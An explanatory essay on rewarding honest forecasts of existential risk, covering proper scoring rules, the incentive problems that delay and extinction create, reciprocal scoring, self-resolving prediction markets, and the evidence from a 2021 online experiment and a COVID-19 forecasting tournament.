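# Rewarding honest forecasts of existential risk when the answer comes too late or never

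## Why does ordinary accuracy scoring fail for existential risk?

In a forecasting tournament, people put probabilities on future events, and the organisers score the forecasts once each question *resolves*, meaning its answer becomes known. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored the best-known tournaments in the 2010s, with questions such as whether the Assad regime in Syria would fall in 2013. The superforecasters are people identified in these tournaments as the most accurate on such short-run questions. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, report that the winning research programme (their own) had average error scores 25% to 70% lower than those of its comparison groups, over more than 400 questions and four years. One comparison group consisted of intelligence analysts with access to classified information, who bet on events in a prediction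 market.

Existential risks, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI, threaten humanity's survival or its whole long-run future. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) set out a research agenda for using forecasting tournaments to assess these risks. Their central proposal is to supplement accuracy scores with intersubjective metrics, which score people on how well they predict other people's judgments. In reciprocal scoring, the version they favour, skilled forecasters in separate teams try to predict each other's median forecast. They propose this indirect method because scoring forecasts of existential risk on accuracy alone fails in several ways.

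### How a score can reward honesty

The usual tournament score is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster has no control over the second part. The first part is zero when q = p and grows with the square of any shading in either direction, so the best report is the honest one. Statisticians call a formula with this property a proper scoring rule. The squaring matters: if organisers scored the plain gap instead, anyone who believed 6% would do best to report zero. (Karger and his co-authors use a version of the Brier score that is twice as large, which leaves the incentive the same.)

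### Delay and extinction

Suppose the organisers pay $100 minus $100 times the squared error, and a forecaster who believes there is a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 reports 1%. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), gives these figures as the specialists' and superforecasters' forecasts, respectively, in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The misreport lowers the forecaster's expected payment by 0.05² × $100, or 25 cents. If payment comes in 2100, those 25 cents are worth about two-thirds of a cent in 2026, at a discount rate of 5% a year. For the same misreport to cost $100 in today's money, the prize on the question would have to be about $1.5 million, and most of today's forecasters would not live to collect it.

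Delay also takes away the feedback forecasters learn from. In Tetlock's earlier tournaments, accuracy fell fastest among "hedgehogs", experts committed to one big theory, when they made five-year forecasts in their own specialty. Tetlock attributed this to delayed feedback, which weakened accountability and emboldened them to follow theory over data, but the pattern alone can't rule out other explanations.

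Extinction does something worse than shrink the incentive. Organisers can pay only if somebody is alive to pay and to be paid. The term p(1 − q)², the penalty for having been too low when the disaster comes, drops out of the calculation, and the forecaster stands to lose only (1 − p)q². For any belief short of certainty, that is smallest at q = 0. Someone who honestly reports 6% forfeits 36 cents in every future that has a payday and gets nothing back in the others. Raising the prize makes this worse, since it raises the reward for saying zero. So does patience! A forecaster who cares nothing for money in 2100 has no reason to lie; one who cares a great deal does. (A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity leaves plenty of people to settle accounts, so the problem is peculiar to extinction and its near neighbours.)

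### Rare events

Even if forecasters could be paid immediately and extinction didn't prevent payment, the result would tell us very little about who forecast better. If humanity is alive in 2100, a forecaster who gave extinction by then a 0.1% chance beats one who gave it 1% by only about 0.0001 on the Brier score. Survival favors the lower forecast by a likelihood ratio of just 1.009 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 330 independent risks of the same kind, none of which occurred.

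The superforecasters' record doesn't show how accurate they are on very unlikely events, because IARPA's question writers deliberately chose events that looked 10% to 90% likely beforehand. They did so because questions outside that range do a poor job of separating good forecasters from bad. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events get rarer, and add that nobody knows at what point it disappears. Karger says in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

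In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. True probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that being 95% sure the better forecaster scored better would take on the order of a trillion forecasts with the Brier score and a hundred million with the logarithmic score. They conclude that systematic overestimation of tiny risks is empirically undetectable.

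I think the arithmetic supports a weaker claim, however, because most of the noise comes from the two imaginary forecasters answering different sets of questions. If both answered the same questions, the noise would largely cancel, and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough under either rule, or about a thousand if every event had a true probability below 1%. An organiser could collect a thousand rare-event questions that resolve within a year. But no one can test forecasters on a thousand extinctions, and a scoring formula can't show whether skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to extinction.

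The agenda addresses rarity by switching from Brier to logarithmic scoring, in which the score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever actually happened. This rule is also proper, but it treats probabilities near zero differently. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.1% when one believes 1% carries the same expected penalty as reporting 49.1% when one believes 50%, since both are off by 0.9 of a percentage point. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for the first error is almost ninety times as large as for the second. A forecaster who declares an event impossible and then sees it happen gets a score of minus infinity, which no later success can offset, whereas the worst Brier score is finite.

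Narayanan and Kapoor object that such lopsided penalties push an unsure forecaster toward the top of their range. They are partly right, but the effect comes more from averaging than from the logarithm. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.1% or 10% gets the best expected score under any proper rule by reporting the mean, about 3.4%, although the median is 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor grant in a footnote that the rule elicits the mean, but they object that the median may be closer to what people intend by a "true belief". Logarithmic scoring also doesn't fix the delay before forecasts can be scored, or the possibility that forecasters will never be rewarded.

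### Questions that never resolve

Policymakers mostly want to know what a measure would change, and waiting doesn't answer that question even in principle. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a mask mandate. One could ask forecasters how many Americans will die of COVID-19 if the government mandates masks for at least three months, and how many will die if it doesn't. The difference between the two forecasts isn't necessarily the effect of the mandate, because governments impose mandates when things are going badly. A forecaster who is convinced that masks save lives may therefore rightly expect more deaths with a mandate than without one.

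An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a severe wave (600,000 deaths) and a mild one (200,000 deaths) are equally likely, and a mask mandate would cut deaths by a fifth in either. The government imposes the mandate with 80% probability in the severe wave and 20% in the mild one. The correct conditional forecasts are then 416,000 deaths with a mandate and 280,000 without. A reader who mistook the difference for the policy's effect would conclude that the mandate causes 136,000 additional deaths.

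The paper's fix is to have forecasters suppose that the government imposes the mandate *immediately*, with all else held equal, and to compare that forecast with a baseline in which no one intervenes. This removes the political circumstances from the comparison. The baseline has to exclude intervention explicitly because an ordinary forecast of deaths already includes some chance of a later mandate. Unlike an ordinary conditional question, which can be scored if its condition comes true, this better-posed causal question can never resolve, because at most one of the two scenarios happens and nobody can observe deaths in both. The same problem arises when asking how much a treaty or a research ban would lower the risk of extinction.

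### What fills the gap

When forecasters gain nothing from accuracy, other motives have more influence. The most obvious is saving effort, since a number copied from somebody else earns the same reward as a month of modelling. Another is advocacy. Karger and colleagues imagine a team that exaggerates the pace of extreme climate events to build support for a carbon tax its members already want. Reputation can also be a motive. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in the AI safety community a high "p(doom)", one's probability of AI catastrophe, has become a way to signal identity and commitment, though they offer this as an impression, without measurements. Plenty of forecasters surely value honesty for its own sake, but an outsider can't tell which ones.

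Some scholars would deliberately bias the score because they consider underestimating an existential risk a far graver mistake than overestimating it. If organisers weight misses ten times as heavily as false alarms, a forecaster who believes the risk is 1% does best to report about 9%. A reader who knew the weighting could work back to 1%, but only if every forecaster had followed the incentive exactly.

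Karger and colleagues reject skewed scoring rules, which they think would confuse and exasperate forecasters and discredit the field. They would leave the asymmetry between missed disasters and false alarms to policymakers, who can decide how much risk to tolerate once they have unbiased forecasts. If policymakers ignore any risk below 1%, Karger and colleagues would educate them rather than change the forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this division of labour with stylised curves based on tournament data. To catch 84% of real threats, a policymaker must accept a false-alarm rate of 67% with ordinary forecasters, or 50% with superforecasters. A policymaker who dreads missing a disaster can choose to catch 99% at a false-alarm rate of 90%, without anyone distorting the forecasts.

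This seems right to me as far as it goes, and most statisticians would probably agree, but the other side has a point about what happens when policymakers do not learn. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 0.5% saves no one if everyone ignores it. Karger and his co-authors also predict that people who see the threats as imminent will overestimate them and then deny that they are doing so strategically. This is a weak test, because someone who sincerely believes the risk is 20% would give the same forecast and the same denial as someone who is exaggerating.

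### Bets paid in advance

A bet on the end of the world can still pay the pessimist if the optimist pays first. Caplan (2017), an economist who finds AI doom fanciful, published the terms of such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of it. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in 2017. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by the start of 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth at that point. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, for $250 against $500 and with the same deadline.

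The bet's odds tell us very little about anyone's probability of doom. The bet is a loan that the borrower need not repay if the world ends, but so is every other loan, as the economist Scott Sumner pointed out in a comment on the 2017 announcement. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 at 2% above inflation, he would owe about $129 in 2030 instead of $200, and likewise nothing after an apocalypse, so that loan would be better for him than the bet whatever he believed. Caplan, who lent the money, also saw the bet mainly as a wager on interest rates. He would come out ahead if real rates stayed below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in thirteen years. The bet had begun as a joke about using Caplan's winning streak to help the world survive, and Yudkowsky commented that it did not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance.

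Colbourn's terms are steeper, equivalent to borrowing at 19% a year or more after inflation. Someone who accepts them may be very worried, short of credit, or keen to be seen taking the risk seriously. Caplan adds that he has never met a doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, as he thinks sincere doomers should. But someone who expects even odds of survival could well be left with the debt, so the absence of such borrowing is only weak evidence of insincerity.

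Bets put people on record and show roughly which side they are on, but they are useless for measuring small probabilities. A 1% chance of extinction over thirteen years would justify adding less than a tenth of a percentage point to a yearly interest rate, and ordinary doubt about whether the other party will pay affects the rate far more. Bets also can't settle what a policy would have prevented.

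### Gold and silver

As a compromise, Karger and colleagues propose keeping accuracy against real outcomes as the "gold standard" and admitting intersubjective metrics as a "silver" one. The gold standard alone forces a poor choice between likely events that reveal little about extinction risk and revealing events that are unlikely to happen. A deadly naval skirmish in the South China Sea is likely enough to forecast and score, but it would barely change anyone's estimate of extinction. A nuclear attack on Tokyo would change that estimate a great deal, but it is so improbable that asking about it will almost certainly teach us nothing. Intersubjective metrics can score answers to the question people care about within days, because they rely on other forecasters' answers, which already exist.

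They are still scores for predicting opinions, and the agenda's rule is to treat them warily, as imperfect stand-ins. Under that rule, researchers should trust them only where they have been shown to reduce noise (estimates that vary randomly over time or between people), reduce bias (errors that tend in one direction), or help predict objective indicators of the truth. Low noise is weak evidence of accuracy, because a group can agree on the same wrong number. Bias can't be measured on a question that never resolves, because there is no true value to compare the estimates with. The case for trusting these scores therefore depends mostly on whether they help predict real outcomes, which researchers can check only on questions that do resolve.

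## How does reciprocal scoring work, and when does it reward honesty?

To use reciprocal scoring, an organiser recruits forecasters with strong records in earlier tournaments and randomly assigns them to separate teams. Teammates can talk with each other but not with the other team. Each forecaster then submits a number, such as the death toll from pandemics over the next century, and earns a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between that number and the other team's median forecast. Karger and colleagues use the median because a few extreme forecasts have little effect on it. The organiser can pay everyone as soon as both teams have answered. In their 2022 agenda, Karger and colleagues propose pairing every long-run question in a tournament with a reciprocally scored one, so that people give both their own forecast and a prediction of the other team's.

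The idea goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared professional investing to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces from photographs, and whoever comes closest to the average choice wins. Sensible entrants ignore their own taste and guess what the others will guess. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, tries to put this kind of guessing to good use by paying people when their report helps to predict somebody else's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that honesty is an equilibrium if everyone starts from the same prior beliefs, but it is one of many, and equilibria in which nobody reveals anything can pay just as well. Bayesian truth serum, a related method from 2004, asks people for their own answer and a prediction of everyone else's, and rewards answers that prove more common than the group predicted.

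Reciprocal scoring is simpler than either, since it rewards agreement itself. Whether it rewards honesty therefore depends heavily on who takes part and what they expect of one another.

### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Nobody knows beforehand that serious modelling leads to 500 million, and the organiser is running the tournament to find out. Everyone gets a prize if all three answers match, and nobody does otherwise.

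This game has three simple equilibria, or sets of answers where no one gains by changing only their own: everyone says 0, everyone says 100 million, or everyone says 500 million. If Bob and Charlie say 0, Anna loses her prize by saying anything else, however good her model is.

Two assumptions rule out the lazy equilibria. The first is that Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the work. The second is that everyone expects anyone who does the work to reach the same answer. Bob can then win only by matching the one who always works, and he can find her answer only by doing the modelling himself. He will do it if the prize is worth the effort, even if he doesn't know which of the others she is.

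Karger and colleagues add that the argument holds for any number of forecasters. That is true under the all-or-nothing prize, but they recommend a different prize. When the target is the median of a fifty-person team, and Anna works hard while the other forty-nine answer 0, the median is still 0, so everyone answering 0 remains an equilibrium. For the argument to work, forecasters have to believe that about half the other team is working hard. This is a much stronger assumption, though recruiting only superforecasters makes it more plausible. The argument also relies on hard work leading everyone to the same answer, which is doubtful for existential risk. After months in the same tournament, specialists put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 6%, while superforecasters put it at 1%.

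### The model

The formal version of the argument concerns forecasters who want both to be right and to win the prize. Let θ be the best possible forecast. A forecaster who puts in effort e obtains an estimate x, which is correct on average and has an error variance of 1/e, so more work makes it more precise. She then reports f, and her utility is

−a(f − θ)² − b(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f̄ is everyone's average report, a is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, b is the size of the prize, and C(e) is the cost of her effort. She knows neither θ nor f̄ when she reports, so she has to use her expectations of them. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives her best report:

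f = [a/(a + b)] × E(θ) + [b/(a + b)] × E(f̄)

This is a weighted average of her estimate of the truth and her estimate of what the others will say. (The 2021 paper printed the weights without dividing by a + b, and the 2022 agenda corrects them.)

Suppose the others all report their own estimates. Their errors cancel, so f̄ equals θ. Her best guess about θ is x, so both terms of the average are x, and she reports x. In this model, the benefit of slightly more precision is (a + b)/e², so a larger prize b makes people work harder, and everyone stays honest.

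All of this depends on x being her best guess about θ, which is true only if she had no idea about θ before doing her own research. Karger and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote, where they give every possible value of θ the same prior probability. Taken literally, this assumption means that a forecaster who hasn't yet looked into pandemics considers a toll of ten deaths as likely as one of ten million. It also means that there is no well-known estimate she can be sure the others have seen.

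### What everybody already knows

Real forecasters share a lot of information, and they know that they do. Suppose they have all seen a public estimate with precision p (the inverse of its error variance), and each also has a private estimate with precision e. An honest forecaster weights the two by their precision, so her private estimate gets a weight of e/(p + e).

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, solved a game in which players have the same two goals, matching the truth and matching each other. They were interested in how markets react to announcements by central banks. Write s for a/(a + b), the share of a forecaster's motivation that comes from the truth and not the prize. In the notation used here, the equilibrium weight on private information is

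s × e/(p + s × e)

which is smaller than the honest weight whenever there is a prize and any public information at all.

If p = e = 1 and s = 0.2, a forecaster with a public figure of 100 million pandemic deaths and a private estimate of 500 million believes the toll will be 300 million. In equilibrium, however, she reports about 167 million.

The gap comes from her expectations about the others. Since she thinks the truth is around 300 million, she expects their private estimates to average 300 million. But they give half the weight to the public figure, so she expects their beliefs to average 200 million. By the same reasoning, she expects them to estimate the average belief at 150 million, and each further round of second-guessing brings the number closer to 100 million. Her report blends the numbers from all these rounds.

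Recruiting more forecasters doesn't help, because the same public figure influences all their reports. If the truth is 500 million, honest reports will average 300 million and equilibrium reports 167 million, however many people take part. The equilibrium reports will also be three times closer together, so an organiser who treats agreement as a sign of accuracy will have more confidence in the worse forecast.

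How bad this gets depends on s, which nobody can observe. A forecaster with s = 0.8 would report 278 million, while one who cared only about the prize would repeat the public figure. Raising the prize lowers s, and it can also discourage research. Morris and Shin point out that people have less reason to pay for private information when they are going to underweight it. In the example, with a = 1 and b = 4, the benefit of slightly more private precision is 44% lower than it would be with no prize at all. The claim that organisers can buy accuracy with larger prizes therefore holds only when private information is good enough relative to what is public. (A prize does still pay people to read whatever they are sure the other team will read.)

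Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming any particular distribution of errors. They study two players who earn more the closer their answers are. In one of their examples, players label pictures and score when their labels match. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because her partner may not know what a woodcock is. Waggoner and Chen prove that such schemes have an equilibrium in which people answer from common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on.

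They also prove that no other payment formula can guarantee anything better unless the designer assumes something about how information is spread among the players. If one expert is grouped with people who know only the basics, the others' reports will be the same whatever she has discovered, so a payment based on those reports can't make her best answer depend on what she discovered. This is a problem for existential risk, where the person worth hearing may be the only one who has studied a particular pathogen.

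### Four threats, and how good the replies are

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that private information is a problem, as are bias, laziness and collusion. They give the example of a forecaster who finds a brilliant article in a language few people read. If she thinks the other team will miss it, she can expect to score best by ignoring it. To address this, they propose large teams whose members share what they find. If each member of a fifty-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

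That is the chance that nobody finds the article, but the target is the median, which moves only if about half the team takes the article into account. Without sharing, five of the fifty would find it on average, and the chance that twenty-five would is about one in a trillion. So the finder must tell her teammates and convince them. If each person's chance of finding the article were 1% rather than 10%, the team of fifty would miss it 61% of the time. At 10%, a team of twelve, the size Karger and colleagues used for an exercise on COVID-19 policies, would miss it 28% of the time. These figures assume that people find the article independently, which they don't if they read the same newsletters.

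When sharing works, large teams can bring the equilibrium report much closer to the honest belief, but only if their members know different things. Suppose each team pools fifty independent estimates, each as precise as the public figure, and they average 500 million. With s still at 0.2, the equilibrium report rises to 464 million, not far below the honest belief of 492 million. If the fifty estimates overlap so much that they carry only as much information as five, the report is 300 million and the honest belief is 433 million.

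Bias is harder to deal with, because a forecaster has a reason to misreport as soon as she *thinks* the others are biased. A team might decide that the other side is full of China hawks obsessed with biological war, and mirror their views. Karger and colleagues respond that nobody will expect bias from people with excellent records. Scott Alexander (2021) explains in *Mantic Monday 11/15* that forecasters must all know that they are all good, since good forecasters who expect weak answers will give weak answers themselves. Superforecasters meet this condition for short-run questions about geopolitics. But nobody has a record on extinction, and a forecaster who admires her colleagues' general accuracy can still be fairly sure that they will all underestimate one particular risk, in which case the scoring rewards her for underestimating it too.

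To prevent laziness, the organisers would recruit people who value their reputation for rigour, require regular contributions to team discussions, and hold contests within each team for the best written rationale. These measures seem sensible, but they would work just as well in a tournament without reciprocal scoring. They also reward effort that judges can see, and a forecaster can copy a number from a famous report and still write a persuasive rationale for it.

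Collusion may be the least serious of the four. Two friends on opposite teams who agree to answer 7 gain very little if the organiser compares each of them with the median answer of fifty people. A friend who leaks what the other team is thinking is a bigger problem, since anyone who knows that team's median can copy it. Karger and colleagues would keep team membership anonymous, monitor the discussions, and score people against several teams or against randomly chosen members of other teams. Alexander doubts that these measures would stop a dedicated cheater, but adds that people can cheat in any tournament and most tournaments manage despite it. Monitoring can't detect forecasters who coordinate without contact by each choosing the same round or well-known number.

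### Scoring against someone who knows more

The underlying problem is that the other team hasn't seen a forecaster's private evidence. One way around this is to score her against someone who has. Alexander's post describes a chain of markets on whether America's GDP will exceed China's in 2100. Traders in 2095 predict the answer, traders in 2090 predict the 2095 price, and so on back to the present. People in five years will know at least as much as people do now, so predicting their view should be much like predicting the truth.

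Settling a market at its own final price is riskier. In *Self-resolving information markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) proposed markets that settle on something internal to the market, for distant or counterfactual events. A later review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), argues that an asset with no value beyond its own price is a bubble, and that there is no good reason to expect such a price to be informative.

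Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, which they revised in 2025, offer a more careful design. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports, and give a probability. After each report the market closes with some small probability, and the last report becomes the reference. The last k forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone before them earns

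r × ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′))

where q is the forecaster's own report, q′ is the one just before it, and r is the final one. This is the logarithmic score with the final forecast in place of the outcome, and it pays people for improving on their predecessor. If k is 21 and the market has a 1% chance of closing after each report, a forecaster has an 81% chance of being far enough from the end to earn a score. She can't tell whether she is, so she has reason to take the question seriously.

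The design relies on the fact that if a later forecaster is rational and knows everything you know and more, your best prediction of her belief is your own belief. If you expected her extra evidence to move your estimate in a particular direction, you should have moved it already. Suppose you believe the probability is 30%, and the next person will see a clue that points the right way 80% of the time. The clue has a 38% chance of raising her estimate to about 63% and a 62% chance of lowering it to about 10%. Weighted by those chances, the average is exactly 30%. This reasoning doesn't apply to reciprocal scoring because the other team never learns what you know, so you expect its forecast to be closer to the public figure than yours is.

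Letting the later forecaster see your report, however, creates a temptation to mislead her. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market starts at 50% and the first forecaster's evidence can lead her only to 49% or 99%. Suppose it leads her to 49%. The second forecaster has almost no evidence of her own and will believe whatever the first reports. The first forecaster scores about −0.69 if she reports honestly. If she claims 99%, she scores about −0.06, because the second forecaster follows her and forecasts that agree score better when they are near certain.

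This is why the reference has to be at least k steps away. The people in between bring evidence of their own, which gradually reduces the effect of a lie. How many people are needed depends heavily on how good their evidence is. By the bound that Srinivasan and colleagues prove, 21 forecasters are enough to keep the expected final report within one percentage point of a forecaster's own belief if each person's clue is right 80% of the time. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the number rises to 149. Evidence about extinction is probably closer to the 60% case, and may be even weaker.

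The proof has other conditions. Everyone must be a rational, risk-neutral Bayesian with the same prior, and everyone must know this about everyone else. Different evidence must lead to different probabilities, so that later forecasters can infer the evidence from the probability alone. (*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes letting traders submit the evidence itself.) The most demanding condition is that the forecasters' private evidence must be independent given the true answer. Srinivasan and colleagues note that ordinary prediction markets need much the same assumption, but it poorly describes a field in which many people have absorbed the same few arguments. Equilibria in which everyone repeats the same number are also possible, although they pay nothing to anyone after the first forecaster because no one improves on the previous report. Srinivasan and colleagues left experiments to future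 work.

The honest equilibrium also assumes that forecasters care only about their payments. Peter McCluskey (2024), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets*, considers traders who want to push the forecast in one direction. In a market that settles at its own price, they may be able to set any price they like, because honest traders have no reliable reward for opposing them. With a random final forecaster, McCluskey estimates that M manipulators among N traders have an M/N chance of distorting the payments, so five in a hundred would succeed 5% of the time. This estimate is probably too low, because manipulators who report earlier also influence an honest final forecaster who trusts their reports. Evidence from the forecasters in between can outweigh one false report, but it may not outweigh several in the same direction, and one person with ten accounts counts as ten traders.

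McCluskey also finds honest trading more plausible if there is at least a small chance that the real outcome will settle the market. On questions such as whether AI will destroy humanity, McCluskey expects weak evidence to accumulate over time, which would give later traders the better information that the method needs. But the market would be biased against scenarios in which the disaster comes before anyone learns anything new.

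## Are forecasts made this way accurate?

Most of the evidence on reciprocal scoring comes from an online experiment and a COVID-19 forecasting tournament, which Karger and colleagues reported together in 2021. The experiment used questions that resolved within a month, so the researchers could compare the forecasts with what happened. In the tournament, forecasters estimated how various policies would affect the death toll, and nobody can ever check those estimates.

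### The online experiment

In early June 2021, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website where members of the public take part in studies for pay. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including new COVID-19 cases in New York, vaccinations in India, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, they gave five numbers: the values they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below.

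The researchers paid each participant $5 and randomly assigned participants to three groups with different rules for winning one of five $100 bonuses. In the Brier group, the bonuses went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes. In the reciprocal group, they went to those closest to the average forecasts of a superforecaster panel. In the control group, winners were chosen by lottery. After the researchers excluded people who rushed, failed comprehension checks or gave illogical answers, 1,284 participants remained. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

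The main measure was the squared distance between a participant's middle (50%) forecast and the outcome. The researchers averaged it over the ten questions and rescaled it so that zero is the control group's mean and one unit is that group's standard deviation. Lower is better. (The control group's own median is below zero because a few wild forecasts pull up its mean.)

| Group | People | Median error, middle forecast | Median error, all five forecasts | Median minutes spent |
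|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, the Brier and reciprocal groups scored almost the same (p = 0.40), and the reciprocal group clearly beat the control group (p = 0.001). The reciprocal group had the lower median error on four questions, the Brier group had the lower error on one, and they tied on five. None of these differences was statistically significant. A smaller pilot a year earlier also found no significant difference between the two methods.

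The experiment found no significant difference between reciprocal and Brier scoring, but it was too small to show that they work equally well. By mean rather than median error, the Brier group was 0.18 below the control group and the reciprocal group was 0.12 below. The gap of 0.06 between them has a margin of error of about 0.13, so reciprocal scoring could be slightly better than Brier scoring, or it could have none of Brier scoring's benefit. On means, even the reciprocal group's lead over the control group isn't statistically significant. But medians are the better choice for data with such extreme outliers, and the researchers had committed to them in advance, so that lead is probably real.

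The Brier group did better on the measure that uses all five forecasts (p = 0.03), but this measure penalises people for honestly reporting a wide range. It adds up the squared distances between each of the five numbers and the outcome. In the paper's example, a forecaster gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees for New York, and the temperature turns out to be 75. Her total penalty is 1,125, but it would have been 125 if she had claimed to be certain by answering 80 five times. The expected penalty is lowest when all five numbers equal the forecaster's mean estimate, so the measure isn't a proper scoring rule.

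The Brier group's typical range from the 5% to the 95% forecast was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight questions and equally wide on the other two. The Brier group's better score may therefore reflect narrower ranges rather than better ones.

### What the participants were predicting

People in the reciprocal group predicted the forecasts of superforecasters, not each other's as in the full method. The instructions described the superforecasters as exceptionally accurate and unusually free of bias. They also said that the superforecasters' scores would depend on matching other superforecasters, but according to the paper's methods description, the superforecasters competed on Brier scores. They therefore had a reason to be accurate, and the experiment couldn't show whether two groups scored against each other would settle on the same low-effort answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation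 without ground truth* argues that the design is closer to proxy scoring, in which a crowd's forecast stands in for the outcome, than to reciprocal scoring.

The reciprocal group was told in its instructions that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, and participants seem to have followed this advice. On seven of the ten questions, the Brier group's median forecast was closer to the superforecasters' median than the reciprocal group's was. For new COVID-19 cases in India, for example, the superforecasters' median was about 75,000, the Brier group's 118,000 and the reciprocal group's 122,000. The reciprocal group had a reason to predict the superforecasters' answers but was no better at it than the Brier group, which had a reason to predict the outcome. This suggests that both groups made ordinary forecasts. Karger and colleagues hope people will respond to reciprocal scoring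 this way, but here the advice may have influenced participants more than the scoring did.

Other experiments suggest that such advice can have a large effect. The same review describes a study by Weaver and Prelec in which people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, whereas people making real donations gave 44%. When the researchers told another group that the scoring system rewarded honest answers, without explaining how it worked, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. In the online experiment, the control group's instructions did not encourage accuracy and asked for opinions as if participants were talking with friends. The group's larger errors could therefore come from differences in instructions, incentives or both.

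The five bonuses also average only about $1.20 per person across more than 400 people. A forecaster who wants to finish in the top five may do better by gambling on an unusual answer than by reporting what she believes. The Brier group had the same incentive, so the experiment didn't compare reciprocal scoring with a truly proper rule.

The experiment's biggest limitation is probably that participants had little private information. They spent about four minutes on each question and all received the same link to historical data. In theory, reciprocal scoring distorts forecasts when someone knows something the reference panel doesn't, and that problem was unlikely to appear in this experiment.

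### The COVID-19 tournament

For the tournament, in August 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records, 22 of whom were in the final sample. The forecasters worked alone for four days, then discussed the questions with their teammates for the rest of the two weeks. They estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020, and how many would die under each of 13 policy options (11 single policies and two bundles). For 2021, they considered only five of the options. Reciprocal scoring determined their bonuses.

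The forecasters expected the most from a bundle of a three-week stay-at-home order, a federal mask mandate and free masks for everyone, which they estimated would save 48,000 lives in 2020. They estimated that the stay-at-home order alone would save 27,500, a ban on gatherings of more than ten people 22,250, and the mask mandate 20,750. They expected a $20 billion prize for developing a vaccine to save no lives that year. Their separate estimates for the bundle's three parts add up to 64,750 lives, so they evidently thought that the effects would overlap.

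The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Karger and colleagues take this as evidence that the method gives stable results, since the teams couldn't communicate. But the bonuses rewarded agreement, and both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news stories. Part of the ranking is also common sense, because a bundle of policies should usually save at least as many lives as any one policy in it. No comparison team answered the questions without reciprocal scoring, so we can't tell how similar the rankings would have been without it.

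The 2021 result is especially hard to interpret. Two random rankings of five policies have a 1 in 120 chance (about 0.008) of matching perfectly, so the reported significance level (p < 0.001) can't come from comparing a single ranking of five policies from each team.

The estimated effects also depend on how the forecasts are combined. Subtracting the median forecast under each policy from the median baseline forecast gives an estimated 30,000 lives saved for the mask mandate and 15,000 for the vaccine prize. The paper lists these effects as 20,750 and zero. The prize ranks last on the paper's list, but not when the effects are calculated by subtracting the medians.

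### Deaths and later studies

Only the baseline forecasts could be compared with actual outcomes. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. Karger and colleagues describe this as close to the forecasters' 75th percentile, but it fell between that percentile (333,000) and the 95th (450,000). The forecasts for 2021 were much worse. The median was about 110,000, and the forecasters saw only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths in the whole year. By 29 September, the number had reached almost 317,000.

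Two forecasts about one pandemic are weak evidence of a method's general accuracy, since anything that prolonged the pandemic could make both wrong. The 2020 forecast was also in line with other projections at the time. Still, the teams agreed closely about the policies but badly underestimated the deaths those policies were meant to prevent. If a policy reduces deaths by a fixed percentage, a team that underestimates deaths also underestimates the lives the policy would save, although its ranking of policies could still be right.

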